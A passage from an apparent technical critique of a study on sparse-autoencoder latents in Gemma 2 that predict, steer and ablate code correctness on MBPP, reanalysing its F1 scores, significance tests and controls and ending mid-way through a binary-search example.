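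The second measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged tasks that belong to the class in question) with recall (the share of that class that the predictor flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The failure predictor scores 0.821, while the success predictor scores only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. They suggest using the failure predictor to alert human reviewers.

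F1 depends heavily on how common the class is, however, and failure is common here. Tahimic and Cheng do not print the number of test tasks in each class, but their percentages allow a reconstruction. A test set of 116 passing and 272 failing tasks reproduces the 29.9 per cent pass rate and the precision and recall of both predictors. It also fits the later steering results, where 14.66 per cent of passing programs is 17 out of 116 and 4.04 per cent of failing ones is 11 out of 272. With these counts, it is easy to work out what a rule that ignores the latents would have scored:

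| Rule | Tasks flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 381 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Call every task a failure | 388 | 272 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Success predictor | 265 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Call every task a success | 388 | 116 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.460 |

Calling every task a failure gives a slightly higher F1 than the latent does. The failure predictor flags all but 7 of the 388 tasks, so a reviewer who relied on it would check nearly all of them. Of the 7 tasks it doesn't flag, 4 also failed.

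The threshold probably explains much of this. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a classifier carries no information, flagging every example gives the best F1. It also shows that when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the best F1 it can achieve. For an F1 of about 0.82, that means flagging any task with more than a 41 per cent chance of failure. Gemma fails 70 per cent of the tasks, and a weak predictor will seldom put a task's chance of failure below 41 per cent. So if Tahimic and Cheng chose the threshold that gave the best F1, as Ferrando and colleagues seem to have done for a similar latent, we would expect their latent to flag almost every task.

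The success predictor scores 0.504, against 0.460 for its own trivial rule. It also makes the more useful alarm if a reviewer treats the tasks it doesn't flag as likely failures. It leaves 123 tasks unflagged, and by the reconstructed counts 103 of these failed, which is 84 per cent against 70 per cent overall. It would still miss most failures, because the other 169 are among the tasks it flags as successes.

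The claimed asymmetry between error and correctness has little support. The two latents have about the same AUROC, and the gap between their F1 scores is mostly due to 70 per cent of the benchmark's programs failing. At that rate, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.824 and always predicting success gives 0.460, so any pair of weak predictors would show a similar gap.

### Why F1 rises with temperature

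Tahimic and Cheng also had Gemma write programs at higher temperatures, up to 1.4, which make it pick unlikely tokens more often. The failure predictor's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, while the success predictor got worse. They take this as a sign that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is, and that the success predictor relies on superficial formatting.

There is a simpler explanation. The latents are read at the end of the prompt, and temperature only affects what Gemma writes after that. The prompt is the same, so the activations are the same too. Unless the threshold moved, the predictor flags exactly the same tasks at 1.4 as at 0, and only the test results can have changed. A small model that samples at temperature 1.4 will write a lot of broken code. If a share $p$ of all programs fail, calling everything a failure scores

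$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Labelling every program a failure gives an F1 of 0.986 when about 97 per cent of the programs fail. Labelling them all successes would then give an F1 of only about 0.05, so a falling F1 for the success predictor is also unsurprising.

The chat version of the model passes 38.4 per cent of the tasks, so calling every program a failure would give an F1 of 0.762. Tahimic and Cheng report an F1 of 0.772 for the failure predictor. They argue that the latent stayed reliable through instruction training because its F1 is still above 0.75, but the score from calling every program a failure is above 0.75 too.

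### A probe on Qwen3-4B

A model may have considerable information about whether its code will pass even when a single latent predicts this weakly. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's dimensions, can draw on any combination of directions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) fitted one to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters. The probe reads the last prompt token, which Tahimic and Cheng also used, and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass. The model passed 40.1 per cent of the 444 problems, which came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that ranges from easy to hard.

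Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80 per cent of the tasks and tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.881. Part of that could come from the length of the prompt, since a longer problem statement often means a harder problem, and length alone gives an AUC of 0.657. So Di Cicco estimated from the training tasks how each dimension $h_k$ of the activation varies with the number of prompt tokens $n$, and subtracted that part:

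$$\tilde{h}_k = h_k - (a_k + b_k n)$$

A probe fitted to what remained still reached 0.842.

The wording of a task, though, reveals much more about its difficulty than its length does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted from the prompt whether at least one of a model's five attempts at a LiveCodeBench task would pass. Their probes reached 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. A classifier given only the words of the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached 0.86 and 0.84, and for a third model it beat the probe by 0.83 to 0.81. Without the same baseline on Di Cicco's 444 tasks, we can't tell how much of the 0.842 required access to the model's internals.

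There is some evidence that such probes pick up more than a task's general difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems for which they had student results, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own successes predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny edits to each task's prompt, such as changing one letter, and fitted a separate probe for each task to predict which edits would still result in working, secure code. The average AUC was about 0.70. General difficulty cannot explain that result, because each probe dealt with only one task. But they edited each token in up to 18 ways and divided the edits at random between training and test, so a probe could have learnt which words are risky to damage.

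The signal also seems to be mostly present before the model starts writing the code. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, fitted classifiers to Qwen3-Coder at several points in its LiveCodeBench answers. The AUROC was 0.863 at the first token of the answer and 0.903 at the last token of the code.

An AUROC of 0.6 is low compared with these figures, although the comparison is loose. Gemma-2-2b is a smaller model without instruction training, and LiveCodeBench's wide range of difficulty makes outcomes easier to predict than on a set of short exercises. A single latent can do better, though. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an earlier Gemma chat model that separated right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.732. The missing experiment is a linear probe on Gemma's residual stream for the same MBPP tasks. If it scored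 well above 0.6, most of the information about whether a program will pass would lie in other latents or in the part of the stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and intervening on one latent would affect only a fraction of that information.

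## Adding a correctness latent while Gemma 2 writes code

Tahimic and Cheng tested steering with two latents from their search. Latent 11225 at layer 16 was active more often before programs that passed, and latent 2853 at layer 25 was active more often before programs that failed. They added each latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, while Gemma generated programs for the held-out tasks, then ran those programs against the tests.

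At temperature 0, Gemma would write the same program again without steering, so when a program changes, the added vector is almost certainly the cause. But any vector of reasonable size will change some programs, so the experiment has to show that this one improves them, and that it does so because of its link with correct code.

### Choosing the strengths

To choose each strength, Tahimic and Cheng first tried values 10 apart to find the range in which the vector had an effect, then ran a golden-section search within that range. Golden-section search is a way to find the top of a curve with a single peak. It measures two points inside an interval, discards the end beyond the worse point, and repeats, shrinking the interval by about 38 per cent each time.

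For the success latent, the researchers chose a steering strength of 29 because it gave the highest correction rate. That value is imprecise because they tuned on only a tenth of MBPP, about 97 tasks, of which Gemma would fail roughly 68. If the best strength repairs about 4 per cent of those, it repairs about three programs, so the result on a single program can determine whether 29 or a neighbouring value comes out best. The search also ignored the programs that steering broke. If the researchers had maximised the overall pass rate, they might well have chosen a much smaller strength or no steering at all.

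*CorrSteer* (2025) sets the steering strength from a latent's average activation, which avoids the search and keeps the added activation close to what the model produces by itself. It also chooses latents by their activity on the tokens the model generates. Tahimic and Cheng chose theirs by activity at the last token of the prompt, so they had no evidence about how latent 11225 normally behaves while Gemma writes code.

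For the failure latent they wanted programs that looked much the same but no longer worked. They maximised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(C + S)$$

where $C$ is the corruption rate and $S$ is the average similarity, in per cent, between the Python tokens of the old and new programs. The search chose 287.

This score can rank gibberish above realistic bugs. With no steering, $C$ is 0 and $S$ is 100, so the score is 50. A latent that broke 30 per cent of the programs with small, realistic bugs and left similarity at 90 would score 60. A latent that broke every program by producing gibberish, with a similarity of only 25, would score 62.5.

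### Eleven programs repaired, seventeen broken

Adding latent 11225 at strength 29 repaired 4.04 per cent of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66 per cent of those that had passed. Based on the reconstructed counts of 272 failing and 116 passing programs, it repaired 11 and broke 17. The number of passing programs fell from 116 to 110 out of 388, or from 29.9 to 28.4 per cent.

Tahimic and Cheng note that the corruption rate is nearly four times the correction rate. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because Gemma had more than twice as many failing programs to repair as passing ones to break. If steering had no connection with correctness and just replaced some programs with others of the same average quality, the pass rate would stay about the same. Repairs and breakages would then be about equal in number, so the corruption rate would still be more than double the correction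 rate.

The observed counts are compatible with that. If each of the 28 changed results were equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 17 would occur about a third of the time. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that adding the latent improves Gemma's code overall, and only weak evidence that it makes the code worse.

Individual repairs can still be real improvements. In one task, Gemma had to write a function that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Its first version was a single line that returned `dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`, which lists the characters but gives each a count of 0. With the latent added, Gemma wrote a loop that starts each new character at 1 and adds 1 each time the character recurs. For "hello", this version returns a count of 2 for "l" and 1 for each other letter.

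Tahimic and Cheng also looked at which output tokens the latent's decoder direction makes more likely, and found mainly formatting, such as spaces, tabs and comments. They contrast this with the repairs, which change what a program does, and conclude that steering experiments reveal more than lists of tokens do.

Formatting might explain the repair. Steering towards line breaks and indentation makes a one-line answer less likely, and a model that has begun an indented block has to fill it, for example with a loop. For counting characters, the longer program is the correct one. On another task, the one-line answer may have been correct and the longer version may have introduced a mistake, so steering would break some programs as well as repair others. A first check would be to compare the length of programs before and after steering. A stronger check would be to raise the probability of line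 breaks and indentation directly, without the latent, and see whether the same 11 programs start to pass.

Di Cicco looked for a direction more closely related to repair by comparing Qwen3-4B's activations on failing attempts with those on their successful corrections, but there were too few successful corrections to estimate one. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) got further with six diffusion models for code, which write a whole program by refining it repeatedly instead of from left to right. Linear probes could read information about correctness from all six, but steering towards correctness gave no reliable gain.

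### What the significance tests compare

Tahimic and Cheng describe the correction rate as statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. They used one-tailed binomial tests, which assume a true success rate and calculate the probability of getting at least as many successes as the experiment did.

One test compares steering with no steering. Without steering, Gemma repeats its failing programs, so the correction rate is zero by construction. If the true rate were zero, no program could be repaired, so a single repair would give a p-value of zero. Passing this test shows that the vector changed something, but almost any vector large enough to alter the text would also pass, since some of the failing programs must have been close to working.

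A more informative comparison is with the control, latent 4801 at layer 1, which did not distinguish passing tasks from failing ones. Tahimic and Cheng added it at the same strength of 29. They print the p-value next to the correction rate without saying which comparison it belongs to. For 11 repairs out of 272 to significantly exceed the control's at the 0.001 level, the control would have to repair no more than 3 programs. At the usual 0.05 level, it could repair up to 6.

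Both limits are too lenient, because the binomial test treats the control's rate as known exactly, although that rate also comes from a handful of programs. Under a test that allows for chance in both counts, the difference would be significant, even at the 0.05 level, only if the control repaired no more than 3 programs. Under either test, the claim that latent 11225 does better than an unrelated direction depends on a few programs.

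The control is also added 15 layers earlier, at layer 1 instead of layer 16. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so an addition of 29 units is probably larger relative to the stream at layer 1, and every later layer processes the change. A difference in repairs could therefore come from the layer rather than the latent's link with success. Random vectors of the same length, added at layer 16, would be a fairer comparison.

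The significance tests also don't count the programs that steering breaks. A vector could repair significantly more programs than the control and still lower the pass rate by breaking more programs than it repairs.

### The failure latent and the digit 8

Adding latent 2853 at strength 287 made Gemma repeat the digit 8. In Tahimic and Cheng's example, Gemma wrote a correct function for the volume of a sphere without steering, but the steered version contains a run of 8s.

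The decoder direction explains this, because the tokens it makes more likely are mostly forms of "eight". Layer 25 is the last of the model's 26 layers, which are numbered from 0, so a vector added there acts almost directly on the choice of the next token. Repeatedly choosing 8 was enough to produce the broken sphere function, even if Gemma had interpreted the task correctly.

The control latent also reduced Gemma's output to nonsense at a strength of 287, nearly ten times the strength used for the success latent. Adding a latent that strongly can ruin the text regardless of what the latent represents. The programs fail their tests because they are nonsense, which has nothing to do with how Gemma represents bugs.

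It is unclear why a latent for the number eight is active on more failing tasks than passing ones. Tasks with many numbers in their tests may be harder, or the latent may have ranked first by chance in a search over several hundred thousand candidates.

Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge the failure and conclude that separation scores are ineffective at finding latents for incorrect code. One latent is also weak evidence for this conclusion. They could have excluded latent 2853 because of its token list, tried the next few latents in the ranking, and capped the steering strength well below the point where the control breaks down. A latent that made Gemma write an off-by-one error or return the smaller of two numbers would be good evidence of a direction connected with mistakes, but the experiment had little chance of finding such a latent.

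### Attention to the test cases

Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Tahimic and Cheng measured these weights at the last token of the prompt, summed them over all heads in the steered layer, and divided the total among three parts of the prompt: the task description, the test cases, and the `# Solution:` marker that prompts the model to start writing.

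Adding the success latent raised the share of attention going to the test cases by 14.60 percentage points. Adding the failure latent lowered it by 12.69 points and raised the marker's share by 17.54. The description's share fell in both cases, by at most 8 points. If the three shares add up to 100 per cent, the marker must have lost at least 6.6 points when the success latent was added.

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that generating code successfully depends on attending more to test cases than to problem descriptions, and they advise programmers to prioritize concrete tests over elaborate descriptions in their prompts.

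The steering results count against the idea that more attention to the tests causes success. The success latent moved a lot of attention onto the tests, but Gemma then passed 110 tasks instead of 116. The analysis might still be right about the 11 programs that steering repaired, but Tahimic and Cheng do not separate them from the 17 it broke. If attention to the tests rose equally in both groups, it could not explain either outcome.

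They also stress the gap of 27.29 points between the two conditions. That figure subtracts a measurement at layer 25 from one at layer 16, with steering strengths of 287 and 29. In one condition, Gemma was writing 8s instead of code. Attention to the tests may have fallen because the model had stopped working.

The shift in layer 16's attention is also puzzling, because the dictionaries describe the residual stream as it leaves a layer, and a vector added at that point is too late to affect attention in the same layer. The vector was probably added before layer 16's attention block, slightly earlier than the point where the search found the latent.

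An attention weight also shows only where a head takes information from, not what information it passes on or whether later layers use it. Researchers can test the advice about prompts without latents or attention weights, by shortening the description in some prompts, removing tests from others and counting how many programs pass.

### The same latent in the chat model

The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained mainly on the base versions of Gemma 2, with some trained on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model for comparison. Tahimic and Cheng used the 2-billion-parameter model and applied the latents and steering strengths from its base version unchanged to its instruction-tuned version.

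Adding latent 11225 repaired 2.93 per cent of the chat model's failing programs. The chat model passes 38.4 per cent of the tasks, or 149 out of 388, so this is 7 programs out of 239. The difference between 7 repairs here and 11 in the base model could easily be due to chance.

Tahimic and Cheng take the result as a sign that mechanisms for code correctness form during pre-training and survive instruction tuning. They again report p below 0.001, but they mention no control latent and give no corruption rate for this experiment. With seven repairs, steering would break more programs than it fixed if the corruption rate exceeded 4.7 per cent (7 of the 149 passing programs), which is a third of the rate in the base model.

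Steering that disrupts one model will usually disrupt a closely related one, so some repairs would be likely even if latent 11225 had no special role in correctness. The chat model's 7 repairs would be stronger evidence of such a role if they were mostly on tasks that steering had also repaired in the base model, and if the control latent repaired different tasks.

### Steering only when failure is predicted

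Constant steering breaks programs that were correct without it, so Tahimic and Cheng propose adding the success latent only when their failure predictor indicates that Gemma will fail. They don't report testing this, but their published rates are enough to estimate its effect.

The predictor flags nearly every task, including 113 of the 116 that Gemma would have passed without steering, so at that threshold selective steering would leave only three correct programs unsteered. If flagged tasks respond to steering at the same rates as the rest, selective steering would give almost the same result as constant steering.

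A gate (a rule that decides when to steer) is worth having only if enough of the tasks it selects are failures. Let $q$ be that share. Steering repairs 4.04 per cent of the failures and breaks 14.66 per cent of the successes, so it gains programs when

$$0.0404\,q > 0.1466\,(1 - q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 0.78. The failure predictor reaches 0.70. The success predictor makes a better gate, because 84 per cent of the tasks it leaves unflagged are failures.

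| When to add the latent | Tasks steered | Repaired | Broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| Always | 388 | 11 | 17 | 28.4% |
| Failure predictor flags the task | 381 | about 11 | about 17 | 28.4% |
| Success predictor does not flag the task | 123 | about 4 | about 3 | 30.2% |
| Only when Gemma would fail | 272 | 11 | 0 | 32.7% |

The last row is the ceiling. Even a perfect gate would add less than three percentage points, because the latent repairs so few programs.

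A better predictor would help, but only partly. If a probe on Gemma matched the AUC of 0.842 that Di Cicco's probe reached on Qwen3-4B, and its scores formed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a net gain of 4 or 5 programs.

These estimates assume that steering is equally likely to fix every failing program, which is doubtful. The tasks most likely to fail are presumably the hardest, and a small intervention like steering seems more likely to fix a program that was nearly right. A gate would need to predict which programs steering will help, rather than which programs will fail.

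In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering across 1,273 medical questions. The probe could partly identify failures in which Llama-3.1-8B reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually gets right. However, none of the 29 versions of steering in the main experiment reliably improved accuracy. Liu had more success using a probe to decide when the model should decline to answer, which is closer to Tahimic and Cheng's other proposal, an alarm for human reviewers.

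Predicting the useful cases directly may not be enough either. To shorten the answers of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, *VERS* (2026) steered it away from passages of doubt in its mathematical reasoning. A few of those passages correct a mistake, so a probe switched the steering off when it predicted that a correction was about to begin. The probe had an AUC of 0.84, but using it did not improve the balance between accuracy and length. Only 1.8 per cent of the passages of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, so there were few corrections to preserve.

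Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, intervened in Llama 3.1 8B's mathematical reasoning only when a classifier predicted a wrong answer. This modestly improved accuracy over both constant intervention and none. Unlike a gate at the end of the prompt, their classifier could use activations from late in the reasoning, when a mistake may already have happened, and it reached an AUC of up to 0.87. Classifiers that used only the first steps averaged about 0.63, close to the 0.6 of the Gemma predictors.

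If gated steering raised Gemma's pass rate, most of the improvement might come from the gate rather than the correctness latent. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried gated steering on AI agents to reduce how often an overseer had to step in. On a Qwen model, control directions applied with the same gate had no effect. On a Gemma model, a direction for writing style cut interventions by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the direction for the target behaviour. A trial of gated steering for code would therefore need to test a control latent with the same gate.

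Each MBPP prompt contains the three tests that decide whether a program passes, so a programmer can run Gemma's first program and add the latent only if it fails. This keeps all 116 correct programs and gains the 11 repairs, but Gemma has to make a second attempt at the other 272 tasks. It could also make that attempt without steering, at a slightly higher temperature, and some of the new programs would pass. Latent 11225 is useful here only if it repairs more programs than a retry without steering, and Tahimic and Cheng did not compare the two.

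## Removing the same latents from Gemma 2's weights

Besides steering, Tahimic and Cheng edited Gemma 2's weights so that the model could no longer write along a latent's direction, then had it attempt the same held-out tasks. They did this separately for the success-linked latent 11225, the failure-linked latent 2853, and the control, latent 4801 from layer 1. Without the success-linked direction, Gemma failed most of the tasks it had previously passed, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code.

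### What the edit takes away

The method, weight orthogonalisation, comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studies why chat models refuse harmful requests. The method edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, the position matrix in models that have one, and the output matrix of every attention and MLP block. Gemma 2 has no position matrix, so there are 53 matrices to edit, the embedding matrix and two in each of the 26 layers.

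Once none of these matrices can write along the latent's decoder direction $d$, the stream has no component along $d$ at any token or layer. Arditi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to leaving the weights alone and correcting the stream after every block:

$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\, d$$

Setting latent 11225's activation to zero would instead subtract $f_i(x)\,d$, and only at layer 16, so later layers could write along $d$ again. The latent is active on at most 2 per cent of general text, so ablating it would leave nearly all of that text's tokens unchanged. The weight edit changes nearly every token, because $d \cdot x$ is seldom exactly zero. It also removes negative components along $d$, which a latent can never contribute. The experiment therefore tests whether Gemma depends on the direction, and the latent could account for only a small part of the direction's use.

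In Gemma 2 the removal is also probably incomplete. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, unlike the first Gemma models, normalises each block's output as well as its input. This step multiplies every dimension by its own learned gain before the output joins the stream, which can restore part of a removed direction. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an edited block produces $(8, -6)$, which is perpendicular to $d$. With gains of 1 and 2, the block adds $(8, -12)$, which has a component of −4.8 along $d$. The gains can be very uneven. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports values up to about 82 in a Gemma model's final normalisation, which comes after the last layer, though the gains inside the blocks may be less extreme. Tahimic and Cheng mention no correction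 for this, so some of each direction may have survived.

### Ninety-seven programs broken

The percentages fit the same reconstructed test set of 116 passing and 272 failing programs:

| Direction removed | Passing programs broken | Failing programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 11225 (success-linked) | 97 (83.6%) | not reported |
| 2853 (failure-linked) | not reported | 6 (2.2%) |
| 4801 (control) | 22 (19.0%) | 15 (5.5%) |

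The gap between 97 and 22 is far too large to be due to chance, so removing the success-linked direction has an effect that removing the control direction does not.

However, the edited model tended to produce comments or empty strings rather than faulty functions. The comments were relevant to the task, so Tahimic and Cheng infer that the model could still identify the task but could not produce executable code. They conclude that the direction is necessary for code generation, which is close to what they observed. The latent's label, "correct", suggests a different claim, that Gemma needs the direction to get code right. Even the claim about code generation has exceptions, since 19 of the 116 programs still passed.

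The refusal experiments were more selective. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction partly because removing it changed little besides refusal, and the edited models still wrote coherent text. When such a model stops refusing, that is evidence that the edit affected refusal in particular. Gemma could no longer write programs after its edit, so the experiment couldn't show whether removing the latents affected correctness in particular.

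Formatting could explain the loss. Latent 11225's direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments, and Python uses indentation to mark the body of a function. A model that has trouble producing indentation will have trouble writing functions, even if it understands the task. Line breaks may matter too. The prompt ends with `# Solution:`, a Python comment, so anything Gemma writes before the next line break only extends that comment. If the edit also made line breaks less likely, Gemma could describe the solution on that line and never reach the code.

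An experimenter could check this by adding a line break and the first line of the function, such as `def char_frequency(string):`, to the prompt. If the edited model then completed the function correctly, the edit would only have kept it from starting the function.

Another possibility is that zero is a bad replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that removing a component does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may resemble the value for a different input or be one that the later layers never received in training. To separate the two, they compared setting a component to zero with setting it to the constant that did the least harm, since both methods delete the same information. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to name the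 person who received something, the best constant for the median component caused only 11.1 per cent of the loss that zero caused.

For an SAE latent, zero is the usual value. For the stream's whole component along $d$ it may be very unusual. If that component is normally around 40 on every token of a program, an edited model works from inputs unlike any it saw in training. An experimenter could keep the typical value and remove only the variation:

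$$x' = x + (m - d \cdot x)\, d$$

Here $m$ is the average of $d \cdot x$ at that layer over ordinary coding prompts. If Gemma wrote code again under this version, that would mean the missing constant caused most of the 97 failures, and we could conclude little from them about what information the direction carries.

Stopping a model from writing any working programs is not hard. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, set 14,304 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, about 1 per cent of the total. An existing method had identified these neurons as not specific to any programming language. With three attempts per task, the model had solved between 35 and 49 per cent of tasks in each of five languages, and afterwards it solved none. The neurons are necessary for writing code in the same sense as Gemma's direction, but this result does not show that they distinguish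 correct programs from incorrect ones.

### A test for correctness alone

If the direction carried correctness, its removal should leave Gemma writing complete programs that contain more bugs. A corruption rate cannot distinguish this from a failure to write code. The two columns below describe invented edits that both break 97 of 116 programs:

| Outcome after the edit | Edit that stops code | Edit that harms correctness |
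|---|---|---|
| Does not define the function | 90 | 4 |
| Defines it, but it crashes | 2 | 8 |
| Runs and returns a wrong answer | 5 | 85 |
| Passes | 19 | 19 |

Other studies already make similar distinctions. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) separates programs that do not compile, programs that crash, and programs that run but print the wrong thing. *CodeSCM* (2025) counted syntax, runtime and semantic errors after deleting parts of the prompt. Deleting the natural-language description mainly increased semantic errors, so the models still wrote code but solved the wrong problem. Removing a true correctness direction from Gemma should have a similar effect.

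The first row of the table should be read with care, because an empty file and a file of comments are both valid Python and fail only when a test calls a function that does not exist. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the share of programs that compile separately from the share that pass. This is better than reporting only a pass rate, but a compile check alone would accept most of the edited Gemma's output. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* is stricter. It treated the model as having collapsed when strong steering produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code, and it did not consider correctness reliably measurable in those cases. By that rule, many of the 97 failures would not be evidence about correctness.

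A gentler edit might avoid the collapse. An experimenter could subtract only a fraction $\lambda$ of the direction from each matrix,

$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W - \lambda\, W d^{\top} d$$

and raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. If wrong answers became common while nearly every output still defined the function, that would support a role in correctness. If the share of wrong answers stayed flat until the functions themselves disappeared, the direction would look like part of Gemma's machinery for writing code.

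It is also possible to test the edited model without asking it to write anything. Ribeiro and colleagues built incorrect programs by altering correct ones, for a study of how models represent correctness. With such a pair, an experimenter can measure how strongly Gemma prefers the correct program $c$ to the altered one $c'$ after reading the task $t$:

$$\Delta = \log p(c \mid t) - \log p(c' \mid t)$$

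Both programs need the same line breaks and indentation, so an edit that makes all code less likely should lower both terms by similar amounts. A fall in $\Delta$ across many pairs would mean the model had become worse at distinguishing working programs from broken ones, while a steady $\Delta$ alongside the 97 failures would favour the formatting explanation.

### Fifteen repairs from an unrelated latent

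Tahimic and Cheng expected removing the failure-linked direction to reduce errors. It repaired 6 programs, while the control repaired 15. They take this as further evidence that separation scores do not find useful latents for incorrect code, but the gap may be due to chance. If the two edits were equally effective and repaired entirely different programs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

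Their expectation was also doubtful, because latent 2853 at best tracked tasks that Gemma was likely to fail, and removing a sign of difficulty does not make a task easier. The latent's direction mainly promotes forms of the word "eight", so the edit may have changed few programs.

The control's 15 repairs are the more useful result. Latent 4801 has no apparent link with passing or failing, yet removing it repaired more programs than the 11 that Gemma gained when they added the success-linked latent. The breakages are similar too:

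| Intervention | Repaired | Broken | Repairs as a share of changed results | Programs passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add latent 11225 at strength 29 | 11 | 17 | 39% | 110 |
| Remove latent 4801 from the weights | 15 | 22 | 41% | 109 |

Steering adds a vector at a single layer, while removing a latent deletes its direction from every layer, so the control's count is not an exact baseline for steering. But this latent did not produce a better balance of repairs and breakages than an arbitrary disturbance does, as a correctness latent should.

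Disturbances can repair programs because Gemma always picks the most likely next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores switches the choice, and the rest of the program follows from the new token. Some of these new programs will pass. Sometimes this happens without a deliberate disturbance. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* notes that repeated unsteered runs in a low-precision format passed different numbers of tests. Tahimic and Cheng's baseline of zero repairs assumes that an unedited Gemma would reproduce every program exactly.

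Much larger random changes can even improve a model's scores. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of variants of a model by adding random noise to all of its weights, kept those that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by voting. This raised scores on several benchmarks, including MBPP. They attribute the gains to specialised models with weights close to the original's. But on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from answers that the original model had got right but put in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from answers it had got wrong. Some of Gemma's 15 repairs might likewise be programs that had been nearly right, for instance with stray text after a correct function. Reading the 15 pairs of programs would show whether they were.

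Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that noise can improve results without changing the weights. They instead added a fixed random number to each token's score. With the same selection and voting, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's MBPP score from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent, against 76.1 per cent for noise in the weights. Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote, with no selection, reached 74.4 per cent. These figures combine up to 50 attempts per task, so they don't show how often a single disturbance repairs a program. But they suggest that disturbing the model works much like sampling from it again, and that it can repair programs without affecting any mechanism for correctness.

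### Whether a layer 1 latent is a fair control

Weight orthogonalisation edits every layer, so the difference in layer that weakened the steering control matters less here. The model may still use some directions more than others. A direction that describes the stream well at layer 1 may matter little by layer 16, after many blocks have added to the stream. Yin and colleagues found that lower layers in two code-writing models mostly represent the syntax of particular languages, while middle layers represent meaning that the languages share. Removing an early latent could therefore affect the model less than removing almost any latent from layer 16, even one with no link to success.

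A latent can also have a separation score of zero either because it is active equally often before passing and failing programs or because it is never active on these prompts. In the second case, the control would show the effect of removing from Gemma the direction of a latent that is inactive on coding tasks, which is a weak comparison for a latent chosen because coding prompts activate it.

However, removing the direction of the control, latent 4801, still broke 22 programs, even though a random direction in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional stream holds on average only about 0.04 per cent of the variance. One control is not enough to tell whether 22 is typical. For their steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used ten random latents at the same layer and strength as the latent under test, and reported the spread as well as the average. Ten latents from layer 16 could serve as controls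 here, with ten from layer 25 for the failure-linked latent. They should roughly match the latent under test in how often they are active on coding prompts and in the size of the stream's component along their directions.

A few of the layer 16 controls should also promote spaces and tabs but have no link to whether the code passes or fails. If removing one of these also left Gemma writing comments and empty strings, indentation rather than correctness would explain the 83.6 per cent.

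## Switching off one latent to repair a binary search

Tahimic and Cheng chose latents by how strongly they were linked, on average, to passing or failing across hundreds of tasks. An experimenter can also start from a single mistake, estimate which latents contributed most to it, and switch one of them off. The paper on the CodeCircuit method, published in February 2026, describes such an experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model that Tahimic and Cheng used. Setting one latent to zero stopped the model from making a well-known mistake in binary search.

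### A loop that never ends

Binary search finds a target in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the target could be. Gemma's function returns the target's index or, if the target is missing, the index where it belongs. The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still to search, and the loop runs while `low <= high`. Each pass compares the target with the element at `mid`, halfway between the two ends. If that element is smaller than the target, the function sets `low` to `mid + 1`. If it is larger, the function should set `high` to `mid - 1`, but Gemma wrote `high = mid`.

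Suppose the list is `[1, 3]` and the target is 0. The right answer is index 0, because 0 belongs before 1.

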